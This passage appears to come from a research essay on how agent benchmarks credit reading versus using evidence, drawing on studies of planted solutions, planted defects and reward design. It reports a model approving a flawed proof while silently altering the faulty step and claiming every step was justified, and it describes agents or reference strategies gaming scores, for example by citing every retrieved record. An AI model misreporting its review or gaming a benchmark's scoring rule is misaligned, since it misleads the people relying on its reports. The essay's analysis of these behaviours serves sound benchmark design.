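Under these conditions, recall depends heavily on how well an agent searches. Across the six agents, evidence recall after 25 searches correlated with accuracy at 0.99. gpt-oss-120b searched the most, with a median of 33 searches per question, but had the lowest recall of gold documents (52.0%) and the lowest accuracy (38.0%). GLM 5.1 had the highest recall (78.7%) and accuracy (74.1%), with a median of 14 searches.

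Six agents are too few to establish much from a correlation, so Liu and colleagues also compared agents on the same question. On 366 questions where only some agents retrieved a gold document, those that did were right 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2%. When agents disagreed about the answer, the correct ones had made 14 fewer searches on average. Accuracy can therefore be associated with higher recall but fewer searches. This does not show that searching less makes an agent more accurate, since agents also search for longer because they are failing.

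Even in this collection, retrieving more can raise recall without a matching gain in accuracy. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave two agents 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions each, after placing a wrong answer earlier in the conversation. When they raised the number of results per search from five to twenty, recall of gold documents rose by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 0.5 (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 6.0). The agents opened a gold document about as often as before. Under the weights of the worked example, with accuracy in place of facts used, this change would add 2.1 points to the score, of which 1.7 would be reading credit. The experiment shows that a setting in the harness can raise recall without any improvement in how the agent chooses what to open, though the interval is wide enough that the extra results may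 have improved accuracy.

**Reading can use up a budget the agent needs for something else.** In the worked example, the selective reader gains 0.12 by opening every file, as much as it would gain by using one and a half more facts. If the extra text makes it use two fewer facts, opening every file instead lowers its score from 0.56 to 0.52.

The loss can be much larger than that. Tongyi DeepResearch, another of the agents that Liu and colleagues tested, ended 38.0% of its runs without an answer, overwhelmingly because it ran out of space in its context window. Excerpts from search results took up 85% of that space. The agent was correct on 52.2% of all the questions, but on 84.1% of those it answered. The difference is partly because its unfinished runs were on harder questions.

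A benchmark designer can limit how much an agent reads. If an agent may open only 20 of 100 files, a random reader's expected recall is at most 0.20, and an agent has to choose well to do better. A limit on text is tighter than a limit on files, because files vary greatly in length. In *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), which tests how well systems find the code an agent needs, the median required file has 515 lines and the longest has 10,218. The system that was best at finding required files ranked fourth when scored on the lines it supplied within 8,000 characters. Credit for finding a file can therefore favour a different system from credit for supplying the relevant part of it.

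**The task may be to read everything.** If the owner of the warehouse asks an agent to check every file for errors, all forty are required. Recall is then the share of files the agent has opened, and precision is always perfect. A score that rises with reading volume measures part of what the owner asked for. The review tasks from Smyth and colleagues are of this kind. Searches for a particular set of documents can come close to it. The Stanford NLP Group's online textbook on information retrieval gives the example of paralegals and intelligence analysts, who want recall as high as possible and accept many irrelevant results to get it.

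## How often do agents read the evidence and fail to use it?

Reading credit would be a fair stand-in for attention if agents nearly always used the evidence they saw. *DeepResearch-Slice* (2026), which deals with agents that research questions online, splits the chance of a correct answer into two factors:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved}).$$

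The formula leaves out answers that the agent already knew or guessed. Reading credit measures only the first factor, how often agents read the evidence. It could still rank agents correctly if they rarely used what they read, provided they all used it about equally often. But estimates of how often agents use what they read range from almost 0% to almost 100%, depending on the model, the evidence and what the researchers asked for.

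### Planted solutions

Some of the lowest figures come from an experiment in which Engländer and colleagues planted complete solutions in three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, which sets command-line tasks, and in SWE-Bench Verified, the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the working folder. In AppWorld, which sets everyday chores such as managing email through simulated apps, the researchers added a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

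They counted a *discovery* when an agent ran a command that brought the solution into its context, and an *interaction* when the agent referred to the solution in one of its own commands, for instance to open or run the file. Each agent attempted every task ten times, and the table shows the share of attempts that included each event. They also calculated the chance of at least one discovery or interaction in several attempts, using the same formula that gives a random reader's chance of opening at least one required file.

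| Model | Terminal-Bench: discovered / interacted | SWE-Bench Verified: discovered / interacted | AppWorld: discovered / interacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% / 37.1% | 98.2% / 17.4% | 97.5% / 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6% / 49.9% | 53.4% / 5.9% | 100.0% / 0.3% |
| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned on command-line tasks | 79.7% / 50.3% | 93.9% / 14.8% | 90.8% / 6.3% |

The planted solutions therefore helped less than they could have. gpt-oss-120b's success rate rose from 44.5% to 55.9% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 45.9% to 46.9% on SWE-Bench Verified and from 40.5% to 43.1% on AppWorld.

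On the two benchmarks with a planted file, however, a folder listing that includes "solution.sh" counts as discovery, so an agent that ignored the file may have seen only its name. The experiment mostly shows agents failing to follow up a clue rather than failing to use text they have read. AppWorld comes closer to showing agents failing to use what they read, because the description on the screen stated what the command did.

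Three features of the set-up changed the results, and the first was the choice of tools. Giving agents a file-editing tool in addition to the command line made them less likely to interact with a solution they had discovered, in every configuration tested. With the SWE-agent harness, gpt-oss-120b's interaction rate on SWE-Bench Verified fell from 16.0% to 8.4%, while its success rate rose from 12.0% to 48.6%. The researchers claim that the configurations with the most curiosity also perform best, which holds for the prompts they tried but not for the tools.

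On Terminal-Bench, the share of gpt-oss-120b's discoveries that led to an interaction rose from 17.7% at the lowest reasoning setting to 45.7% at the highest. On AppWorld, it stayed near zero at every setting.

Changing the prompt also raised the rate at which gpt-oss-120b interacted with the Terminal-Bench solution, from 23.1% of runs with a basic prompt to 29.3% when the prompt told it to explore first and 37.1% when the prompt also told it to investigate every file it discovered. The last prompt produced the Terminal-Bench figures in the table. Even with that prompt, gpt-oss-120b left the solution alone in more than half of the runs in which it saw it. This is partly a failure to follow instructions, though an inconsistent one, since the model interacted with the solution at least once in ten attempts on 82.5% of the tasks.

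### Did the solutions look like cheating?

An agent might choose not to use a planted solution because using it would look like cheating. In many settings that would be good behaviour, and a benchmark designer would be wrong to count it as inattention.

Engländer and colleagues also tested whether agents left the evidence unused because they suspected a trap. They had GLM-4.7 read what each agent wrote in the three turns after every discovery and sort the runs without an interaction into five categories. It found no run in which an agent voiced suspicion. Runs in which the agent said it preferred its own approach made up at most 4.9% for any model and benchmark.

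None of the five categories covers agents that avoid the solution because they consider using it cheating. If an agent wrote that using the file would be dishonest, the judge could have put the run under "prefers own approach" or under the category for agents that mention the solution without planning to use it. The latter holds 44.6% of gpt-oss-120b's cases on Terminal-Bench, so it could include a fair number of these runs. On SWE-Bench Verified, more than 96% of the cases for both models contained no mention of the solution, but some of those agents may have avoided it as cheating without writing that down.

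The file names provide better evidence against deliberate avoidance. When the researchers called the Terminal-Bench file "README.md", a name that agents open routinely, gpt-oss-120b interacted with it in 37.5% of runs, compared with 37.1% for "solution.sh". If the model had been holding back for fear of cheating, the innocent name should have raised the rate. The researchers point out that the increase with reasoning effort also counts against this explanation. However, more reasoning could equally give a model more time to decide that using the file would be cheating.

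The objection is still unresolved for AppWorld. The command openly provided the answer, no version of the experiment disguised this, and agents almost never called the command. When told to find and run the Terminal-Bench solution, gpt-oss-120b interacted with the file in 95.0% of runs. This shows that the model could use the file, but the instruction also gave it permission, so the result cannot distinguish inattention from restraint.

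### Planted defects

OverclaimBench, the set of file reviews from Smyth and colleagues, gives nearly the opposite result. Agents reported 83.2% of the planted defects whose evidence they had fully read, and 1.8% of those whose evidence they had not. These figures combine results from twelve models: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5; GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol; Grok 4.6; Gemini 3.1 Pro; GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash; DeepSeek-V4-Flash; and Qwen3.8-27B. Gemini refused three of the five tasks.

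The 1.8% is a useful baseline. The researchers invented the defects, so no model could know about them from training. Agents evidently couldn't guess them either, so almost every report of a defect depended on reading the evidence.

Incomplete reading also accounts for most of the failures. Of 3,420 checks of whether a run had reported a particular defect, 1,702 were misses. Together with the two reporting rates, this implies that agents had fully read the evidence in about 60% of the checks, and that about four in five misses involved evidence they had not fully read. What an agent had read was alone a fairly good predictor of what it would report.

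An experiment points to the same conclusion. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use subagents, the models read more lines and reported 69.6% of the defects, up from 49.9% when subagents were prohibited. Claude Opus 5 rose from 69.7% to 95.7%. Reading more may not be the whole cause, because each subagent also has fewer files to process at once.

How the researchers validated their registry of defects helps explain the high reporting rate. A model had already reported each defect when shown only the relevant files, judged by the same standard as in the full task. These checks make it likely that a miss in the full task is a real miss, but they also favour defects that a model can recognise once it has the right files. Agents would probably report a smaller share of subtler defects.

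Smyth and colleagues studied why an agent can read a defect and not report it. They gave a model a single file containing a flawed mathematical proof and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the flawed step correctly, replacing the weaker condition in the file with the one the standard argument needs, and did not mention the change. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the flawed step was the only one without any.

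The researchers suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory instead of checking the text. If so, parametric knowledge can displace what agents have read, as well as let them skip reading. The researchers present this as an interpretation, and note that an agent could also lose track of a defect before writing its final report.

### Findings outside the assigned task

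In OverclaimBench, finding problems was part of the task. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) instead tested what models do with important evidence that their task does not mention. The title refers to inattentional blindness in people, best known from an experiment in which observers counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

Shin wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung. The models had no tools or files, and the prompt contained the whole text, so every model received both findings. The table shows how often each model reported the life-threatening finding under three instructions.

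| Model | "Report all clinically significant findings" | Detailed work-up of the nodule | Only the nodule, nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |

Shin separates omission from inability by comparing the same model's reports under two instructions. Let $R^{\text{open}}$ be 1 if the model reports the finding when asked for everything significant, and 0 if not, and let $R^{\text{task}}$ be the same for the narrower instruction. The inattentional gap is the average of $R^{\text{open}} - R^{\text{task}}$ over the scenarios where $R^{\text{open}} = 1$, so findings that the model misses even when asked for everything significant do not count against it.

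Not all newer models did better. On 24 of the scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the finding at most 9% of the time under the two narrower instructions. GPT-5 never reported it under those instructions, but many of its replies were empty, which left only nine usable scenarios for the nodule work-up and 21 for the strictest instruction. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the finding in 83% to 96% of cases. The rate was 96% even when the prompt forbade any other finding or safety warning, and in one report the model wrote that it could not "ethically ignore" what it had seen.

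One objection is that the other models were only following instructions. Shin replies that the same is true of people, who miss the gorilla because they were asked to count passes. That reply defends the comparison with human behaviour, but it doesn't show that the models failed to notice anything. A model told to mention only the nodule may detect the collapsed lung and leave it out as instructed. The middle column is more informative, because asking for a detailed work-up of the nodule doesn't forbid a warning. Even there, Shin measured what the models reported and could not observe what they noticed.

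Short answers may explain some of the omissions. In another test, replies to a single question about the nodule averaged 189 characters, compared with 1,770 for the open request, and almost never mentioned the dangerous finding. As Shin increased the number of questions from one to three, the replies grew longer and Claude Haiku 4.5's reporting rate rose from 0% to 88%, while the OpenAI models stayed at 0%.

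### Rewarding coverage in training

A designer might hope that an agent rewarded for finding evidence would also learn to use it. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on questions that need one or more facts from Wikipedia. Each question breaks down into subquestions with known supporting passages. Coverage after search $t$, written $\phi(t)$, is the share of subquestions whose passages have all turned up in the search results. A search earns credit only for raising coverage above its previous maximum:

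$$e_t = \max\left(0,\ \phi(t) - \max_{u<t}\phi(u)\right).$$

Repeating a successful search therefore earns no credit. In the version that worked best, the credit applied to the text of the query that found the evidence, and the final answer received a separate reward.

This raised the average answer score on seven benchmarks to 54.34 out of 100, from 51.25 with training on the answer alone. On a separate set of 1,200 questions, the number with complete coverage rose from 142 to 167, and the number with none fell from 616 to 551. The average number of searches rose only from 2.45 to 2.55, so the improvement came mainly from better searches.

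The model trained with retrieval credit showed little sign of using evidence better, since it did not consistently give better answers than the other model at the same level of coverage. This comparison is loose, because the questions at a given level of coverage differed between the two models. The result is also unsurprising, because the extra credit applied only to search queries. Still, the experiment partly supports rewarding exposure, since finding more evidence led to better answers even without better use of it.

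Huang and colleagues also tried adding 0.25 times the retrieval score to the answer score. This gives retrieval and answers relative weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the same as reading and use in the worked example of the two readers. They checked on saved training runs how often such a bonus would reverse the order of two attempts at the same question. It reversed 0.57% of 2,617 pairs when it used a stricter version of coverage, and 1.49% when it rewarded the answer appearing in the search results. So reversals can be rare in practice, but these attempts all came from small models limited to four turns, which left little room for one attempt to read much more broadly than another.

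### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement depends on whether anyone asked the model to look. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) tested the same agents both ways. Every frontier coding agent tested copied security flaws from existing code into its own, yet when asked to review the results, the agents identified the flaws in 69.9% of reviews on average. In 76.5% of cases, they said they had made the choice to follow the existing code. The agents could recognise the flaws, but the request to write code did not prompt them to use that knowledge.

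A smaller prompt can also help. When Engländer and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-120b as it first saw the planted file and asked whether anything it had observed might be relevant, its interaction rate rose from 37.1% to 53.3%. In the warehouse folder, the owner asks about notice, so an agent that reads the letter is more likely to use what it says about the notice period than its mention of a leaking roof.

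Directly asking agents to find a problem does not always get them to use the evidence. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* asked seven models to find the hidden fault in a simulated network of genes: Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3. Where experiments could distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. They ran a median of 16 more experiments after first seeing the decisive evidence, so they usually had time to reconsider.

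The difficulty was working out what the evidence meant. All seven models received the same records of past investigations. When the record came with the two rival causes and the result each predicted, the models picked the right cause 88% to 100% of the time, even though they had to find the decisive experiment themselves. When they had to derive the predictions, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. Understanding a sentence that extends a notice period requires no such derivation, and recognising most of OverclaimBench's defects presumably requires less of it. Having read the evidence is therefore a better sign that an agent used it when the evidence comes close to stating the answer.

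The third difference is what researchers count as exposure and use. *Question's Gambit* (2026) traces 79 wrong answers from GPT-5.5 working as a search agent. In three cases, the search returned no document sufficient to answer the question. In 53, it returned such a document but the agent neither opened nor cited it, and in the other 23 the agent opened or cited one and still got the answer wrong. So 76 of the 79 errors are failures to use evidence if appearing in the search results counts as exposure, but only 23 are if the agent must have opened or cited the document. The stricter count is probably closer to the truth, because in 44 of the 53 cases the agent never previewed the document.

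*SearchAuditor* (2026) also attributes most failures (77.2%) to what the agent did with the material it had, and the other 22.8% to evidence it never retrieved. In 25.0% of failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text. Liu and colleagues, however, found that missing evidence accounted for most errors (51.6% to 64.1%) in five of their six agents. The exception, Kimi K2.6, had retrieved a sufficient document in 52.0% of the questions it failed.

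These figures are shares of errors, though, and a reading point depends on how often agents use the evidence they see. An agent can use it most of the time even if most of its errors come from the times it doesn't. Kimi K2.6 answered 69.2% of all questions correctly and failed another 16.0% after retrieving a sufficient document. It therefore succeeded on at most about 81% of the questions for which it had the evidence, which is close to OverclaimBench's 83.2%.

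In the gene experiments, rates like these differed too much between models for reading the evidence to be a tolerable substitute for using it. When the researchers gave all seven models the same experimental records and asked them to identify the fault with no further help, the share of correct diagnoses ranged from 37% to 77%, even though every model would have received the same score for reading.

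## When is broad reading the right behaviour?

An agent should open a file whenever what it might find there justifies the time spent reading it. The forty short text files in the warehouse folder take an agent a few seconds to read, while missing the March letter could tie the firm to a warehouse it wanted to leave. Opening all forty is therefore sensible, even though it shows no skill in choosing.

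### What an agent cannot know before it reads

Broad reading is right when the request calls for full coverage. If the owner asks for a check of every file, as in the review tasks of OverclaimBench, an agent that opens ten of forty files and finds no errors has learned nothing about the other thirty. *Active-SWE* (2026) presents a similar case in programming. Its 1,663 tasks ask agents to find and fix several bugs without a bug report, so the agent has no description of a fault to narrow its search.

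A narrow question can also require broad reading. The March letter changed the lease, and a letter from May could have changed it again. To be sure of the 30 June date, the agent has to check every file that might contain a later amendment. Informative file names make that quick, but if the files have names like "scan_0017.txt", the agent can't tell which ones matter until it opens them.

Agents may find selective reading easier on benchmarks than in ordinary work because they recognise the material. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested models on versions of the SWE-bench Verified projects that looked different but worked the same. Models solved 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points fewer tasks at the first attempt than on the original projects. They also took more actions, and 81.6% to 83.6% of the extra actions were for exploring the project and locating the relevant code. An agent that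 goes straight to the right file in a famous project may need to look around much more in a company's private code. A score that rewarded it for opening few files would partly reward it for having seen the project before.

### Missing code and surplus code

The strongest argument for reading broadly is that missing one piece of evidence can ruin an answer, while reading an extra file may do little harm. *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on software repairs, using 848 tasks from 203 open-source projects. An agent receives a description of a problem and returns a ranked list of the code regions it considers relevant, but doesn't have to fix anything.

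To mark these lists, the researchers used successful repairs to work out which lines matter. For each task, they collected at least two runs in which a strong agent had solved the problem, extracted every range of lines the agent had viewed, and kept the lines common to all the runs. If one agent viewed lines 40 to 80 of a file and another viewed lines 60 to 100, they kept lines 60 to 80. Because two agents can succeed with different evidence, the researchers then used a language model to add lines that seemed essential but that agents had viewed in only some runs. They checked the result by hand and removed regions that agents had merely opened often.

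The remaining lines, which the researchers call the core, average 1,578 per task across 4.3 files. The projects average about 180,000 lines in 759 files, so the core is less than 1% of the code. But it covers about three times as many files as the official fix, which changes 1.4 on average, so agents that succeed usually read well beyond the code that needs editing. The core includes only lines that successful agents read, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a valid fix could rely on other evidence.

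In the repair test, they showed an agent 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the core regions and hid the rest of the project. In a second version, they filled the space left by the missing regions with random code from elsewhere in the project. They ran both versions with a weaker and a stronger model, on an easier and a harder set of 150 tasks.

On the easier set, the agents fixed few problems until they could see more than half of the core. The success rate jumped as the visible share rose from 50% to 75%, which suggests that a repair needs several pieces of evidence together. The random code lowered the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points when none of the core was visible, but made little difference once 75% was. On the harder set, the amount of context mattered much less, probably because many of those problems were too hard for the models.

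The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* concludes "Filter less, read more". The experiment supports "read more" better than "filter less". The random code only replaced what the researchers had removed, so it took up about a quarter of the visible text at the 75% level and none at the 100% level. The evidence that agents tolerate surplus code therefore comes from a single, fairly mild condition, and random code is probably easier to ignore than irrelevant code that looks relevant. An agent that opened a whole project of average size would see more than a hundred surplus lines for every core line. At roughly ten tokens a line, the project would also overflow a context window of a million tokens.

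A comparison of search methods also supports reading more. Each method selected five regions per task, and a separate agent attempted the repair using only those. CoSIL, a research system that follows the links between pieces of code, covered 78.8% of the core lines, while five general coding agents covered 14.0% to 19.4%. Repairs based on CoSIL's selections succeeded 59.3% of the time, almost as often as repairs based on the core itself (59.7%). For Codex, the best of the general agents, the rate was 50.3%.

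But CoSIL's selections were also compact. About 90% of the lines it returned had been read in a successful run. Across all the methods, compactness had a higher linear correlation with repair success than the share of core lines covered (0.950 against 0.617), but a slightly lower rank correlation (0.739 against 0.796). With only 14 methods, including random selection and simple keyword search, these figures aren't enough to establish which matters more.

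### Reading before acting

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 transcripts from 19 coding agents to find habits that distinguish the successful ones. Nearly all the agents had attempted the same 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (rank correlation +0.68), and agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). One agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 typically made its first edit after about nine steps, and both agents using that model solved more than 78% of the tasks. The agent built on Claude 3 Opus started editing at once and solved 15.1%.

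These correlations compare agents with one another, and newer models may both wait longer and write better fixes. The six agents examined across tasks of different complexity hardly varied their timing, so the study doesn't show whether an agent would do better by waiting longer. A longer delay also doesn't mean broader reading, since an agent can spend nine steps on one file. The study supports gathering context before acting, but it provides little evidence about how much to gather.

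It also explains why evidence against long runs can mislead. Failed runs were longer than successful ones for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112%. But hard tasks take more steps and fail more often. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared runs on the same task, the successful ones were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for the failed ones. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that for most models, opening more files beyond a certain point is associated with failure. Task difficulty may explain this too. An agent opens many files when a problem is hard to locate, and it might do even worse if it opened fewer.

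### When more text gets in the way

*EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin et al., 2026) provides some of the best evidence against equating reading with progress. The benchmark has 405 tasks about 199 real disasters and extreme weather events. Each event comes with a folder of reports, measurements and satellite data, typically 34 files, and a task requires about seven sources on average. Half of the score is for the answer and half for the process. A language model judges the process by such things as the choice of evidence and the calculations, not by the number of files the agent opens.

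The table shows five of the 25 systems tested.

| System | Tool calls per task | Files per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1-mini | 3.4 | 2.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.8 | 9.7 | 81.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.5 | 10.0 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.8 | 16.4 | 73.5 |
| OpenResearcher | 33.6 | 17.0 | 30.8 |

An agent that opens two files on a task requiring seven sources can hardly succeed, but the two systems that opened the most files here scored lower than the two that opened about ten. The systems use different models, so the table doesn't show that the extra reading lowered their scores. Still, the number of files opened would be a poor basis for ranking these systems. Cui and colleagues found that weak sources and outdated values remained in late revisions of OpenResearcher's answer.

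Experiments with only one model, GPT-5.5, come closer to testing whether surplus text does harm. When the model had to answer without tools, it scored higher with a short summary of the evidence than with the full text of every readable file, at all five reasoning settings. Its best scores were 43.2 with the summary and 29.4 with the full text, which used about six times as many tokens. Some of the difference may come from runs that produced no valid answer, since those count as zero. When the model could choose files and run calculations, it scored 51.3 without extra reasoning and 73.8 at the high setting, though the calculations presumably account for part of the gain over answering without tools.

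Adding irrelevant files to the folder did no detectable harm when the agent was free to leave them unopened (the score changed by +0.4 points, 95% confidence interval −6.8 to +7.3). Telling the agent which files the reference solution used raised the score by 14.7 points (5.5 to 24.7). The agent's main difficulty was finding the right files, and opening all of them is a poor way to do that if the model then has to sort through the text.

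An agent may also read a lot because it can no longer see what it read before, and a benchmark that credits every read would reward it for rereading the same files. Cui and colleagues varied how much of its earlier work GPT-5.5 could see before the harness replaced it with a summary. The process score was 51.6 when the harness summarised most aggressively, 56.4 with a short stretch of history, 63.4 with a long one, and 58.3 when the harness kept everything. With too little history, the agent had to find files again and lost track of where its numbers came from. With the full history, it could reuse old versions of figures it had already corrected. The researchers tested these settings on a small subset of tasks, so the exact order is uncertain.

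### When reading itself does harm

In all of these cases, an agent that reads too much wastes time or loses track of what matters. Sometimes reading also changes the situation. Opening an email can send the sender a read receipt, and a laboratory test can use up the only sample. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether agents notice when reading has such consequences.

The testbed has 60 short stories, called worlds, in which an agent can read two or three records and then travel back in time once to change the past. Under the *lock* rule, whatever the agent has read stays true, so the agent can no longer change it. Under the *info* rule, reading has no such effect.

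In one world, a dance troupe will perform only if its dragon head was on the van and the troupe goes to the correct gate. There is a 30% chance that someone loaded the head. The agent can go back and load it, and can tell the troupe which gate to use. A parade notice names the gate, so the agent should read it. A photo taken after the van left shows whether the head stayed behind. An agent that reads only the notice can load the head and has a 100% chance of success. An agent that also looks at the photo has a 70% chance of seeing the head still on its stand, and if it does, it can no longer load it, so its chance of success falls to 30%.

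There are three families of worlds:

- In the 30 **don't-look** worlds, one record is a trap. Reading it can lock a fact that the agent may need to change.
- In the 15 **must-look** worlds, the agent needs a key record, and reading it locks nothing that matters. Twelve of these worlds also contain a trap.
- In the 15 **look-anyway** worlds, reading the key record also locks a fact, but the agent gains more from what it learns than it loses. In one, a list locks the category in which a lantern is registered. The agent only needs to know the category, so that it can send a friend to the right tent.

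The worlds are small enough that a program can calculate any strategy's expected success exactly. The table shows the results under the lock rule.

| Strategy | Don't-look | Must-look | Look-anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 90% | 96% | 90% |
| Read nothing | 66% | 50% | 51% |
| Read everything | 40% | 51% | 76% |

Under the info rule, reading everything does as well as the best possible strategy in all three families, so broad reading is a safe habit when reading carries no penalty. Once reading is penalised, broad reading is a bad habit in many of these worlds, but reading nothing is no better as a general policy.

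Zhang ran five models on every world twelve times in each main condition. The table shows how they did under the lock rule.

| Model | Read the trap (don't-look) | Succeeded (don't-look) | Read the key record (must-look) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% | 96% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% | 83% |

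The Claude models and Luna seem to have understood the rule. After a trap had locked a change they needed, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted it, and Sonnet usually wrote that the attempt would fail. But they didn't take the rule into account before reading. When Zhang added a note to every record in the don't-look worlds, warning that reading it could make some changes impossible, these three models read the trap in only 1% to 6% of runs. They still read the records they needed, although the note didn't identify which record was dangerous. GPT-4o-mini did not improve.

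The results are better evidence about the nature of this mistake than about how often it happens in practice. The worlds are small and artificial, and they give the rule and the probabilities explicitly, which real tasks rarely do. Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the worlds and also audited them, and no human readers have validated them yet. Rewording the rule without changing its meaning raised Sonnet's rate of reading the trap by 21 percentage points, so the percentages depend heavily on the wording.

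### What a fair score would reward

The right amount of reading depends on whether the user has asked for full coverage, whether the agent can find the answer in part of the material, and whether reading has drawbacks beyond the time it takes. Fair scoring has to account for these differences.

When a task requires full coverage, a benchmark designer has good reason to give points for reading. If a folder contains no errors, a careful reviewer and one that opened nothing can hand in the same report, and only the record of what they read distinguishes them. The score should measure the share of lines that reached the model, counting each line once. It should also include points for errors the agent found and for an honest account of anything it skipped.

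When the answer can be found in the files, a benchmark should award points for answering correctly. An agent that opens two files and one that opens forty deserve the same mark if both correctly answer 30 June. If the user cares about speed or expense, the designer can measure those directly. It would be a mistake to deduct points for opening a file that the agent couldn't have known was irrelevant, and doing so would push agents towards the more serious error of missing something they need.

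Partial credit for reading is hard to justify in these tasks, because the value of evidence isn't proportional to how much of it the agent reads. In the SWE-Explore experiment, agents that saw half of the core fixed few of the easier problems, but a score based on recall would give them half the reading points. Awarding points only for the complete set would fit the jump in success better, but it would also make opening everything the safest strategy. Points for correct intermediate conclusions, such as the six-month notice period, avoid both problems. Recall also can't score the tasks in *Agent Retrieval Bench* where the agent should retrieve nothing, because they have no required evidence.

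If reading has a price, each act of reading should count for what it does to the agent's prospects. Zhang measures this as regret. Let $o$ be what the agent has read so far, $V^*(o)$ its best remaining chance of success, and $Q(o,a)$ its best chance after taking action $a$. The regret of that action is

$$V^*(o) - Q(o,a).$$

At the start of the dragon world, the best chance is 1. Reading the notice leaves it at 1, so the regret is 0. Looking at the photo reduces it to 0.3, for a regret of 0.7. Travelling back without reading anything means guessing between two gates, for a regret of 0.5. The measure therefore penalises both reading the wrong record and failing to read the right one.

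Nobody can calculate these chances exactly for ordinary office work, but a designer can mark certain records as ones the agent had no reason to open, and deduct points if it opens them. The benchmark should also include tasks where the agent needs a sensitive record. Otherwise, an agent could do well by refusing to look at anything.

Which files an agent should read in a folder depends on the request. Suppose one of the forty files is an employee's medical letter, and the file name makes that clear. An agent working out the notice period should not read it. If the owner has asked the agent to check every file for errors, it has to open the letter too.

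## How can designers find out whether a score rewards volume?

The worked example with 100 files shows only that a benchmark can reward volume. To find out whether a particular benchmark does, its designer can grade a few deliberately useless agents, then rescore saved runs of real agents under different rules. Experiments that change how much agents read take more resources, but they give the best evidence of how extra reading affects a score.

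### Useless agents as a reference

An agent that opens nothing and submits nothing should score zero. If it earns a point for reading, the grader has probably matched a file path in the task's instructions. The designer can then ask a real model to do the task without opening any files. A correct answer suggests that the model already knew the facts, found them in the prompt or guessed well. On such a task, a point for reading favours agents that look up what they already know.

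Designers can run a test agent that opens every file and reports nothing, and its score shows how much credit the benchmark gives for opening files. It would score 0.2 under the rule in the worked example and get a quarter of the marks on Milsom's net-worth task. If an agent that attempts the work scores lower, the benchmark ranks it below one that did none. The test agent may have to meet some formal conditions first. In AutoBuddy, a task missing from the agent's list scores zero, so the test agent would score zero until the designer let it list the tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, obtained near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task, and their checklist for designers includes adversarial tests before release.

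The most useful random reader for comparison opens the same number of files as the agent, so any difference in reading credit reflects how well the agent chose. In the worked example, the selective reader opened six files and found 40% of the required ones, while a random reader opening six would find 6% on average. The broad reader found all of them, but so would a random reader that opened all 100 files. If an agent earns high reading credit but does no better than the random reader, the credit comes from volume, although the agent may have had good reason to open everything.

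Agents do some of their reading because the instructions require it. In *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents reconstruct a long, targeted computer intrusion from logs in which fewer than one record in a thousand belongs to the attack. Each agent gets three leads, two of which come from ordinary activity, and must run a fixed query for each before it searches freely. The agent then writes a report citing the records that support each of the attacker's actions.

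When the researchers ran only the fixed queries on the full logs, the results contained sufficient evidence for 16.4% of the actions that the logs could establish. MiniMax-M3 reached 59.0% and GPT-6 Astra 80.3%. An agent that follows the instructions therefore gets about 16 points of exposure without using any judgement. No agent could read everything, because the standard rules let the queries return at most 100,000 records and the full logs contain 109,000 to 231,000.

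The benchmark's main score counts the records an agent cites, not the records it reads. Wang and colleagues confirmed that a report citing complete evidence for every action scores 100% and that an empty report scores 0%, so an agent that read everything but cited nothing would gain nothing. However, the main score makes no deduction for irrelevant citations, so an agent could raise it by citing every record its queries returned. Doing so would have raised GPT-6 Astra's score, averaged over seven versions of the logs, from 48.2% to 75.5%. Designers could detect this strategy with a separate measure the researchers define, the share of cited records that belong to the attack. A designer should build reference agents that exploit whatever the rule counts, whether that is reading or citing.

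Reference agents show what a rule allows, but real agents may not take advantage of it.

### Marking the same runs again

A designer who has saved the runs of real agents can set the weight on reading to zero, recalculate every score and see whether the order changes. Because the runs stay the same, any change in order comes from the scoring rule. Huang and colleagues ran this kind of check on a retrieval bonus and found that it rarely reversed the order of two attempts.

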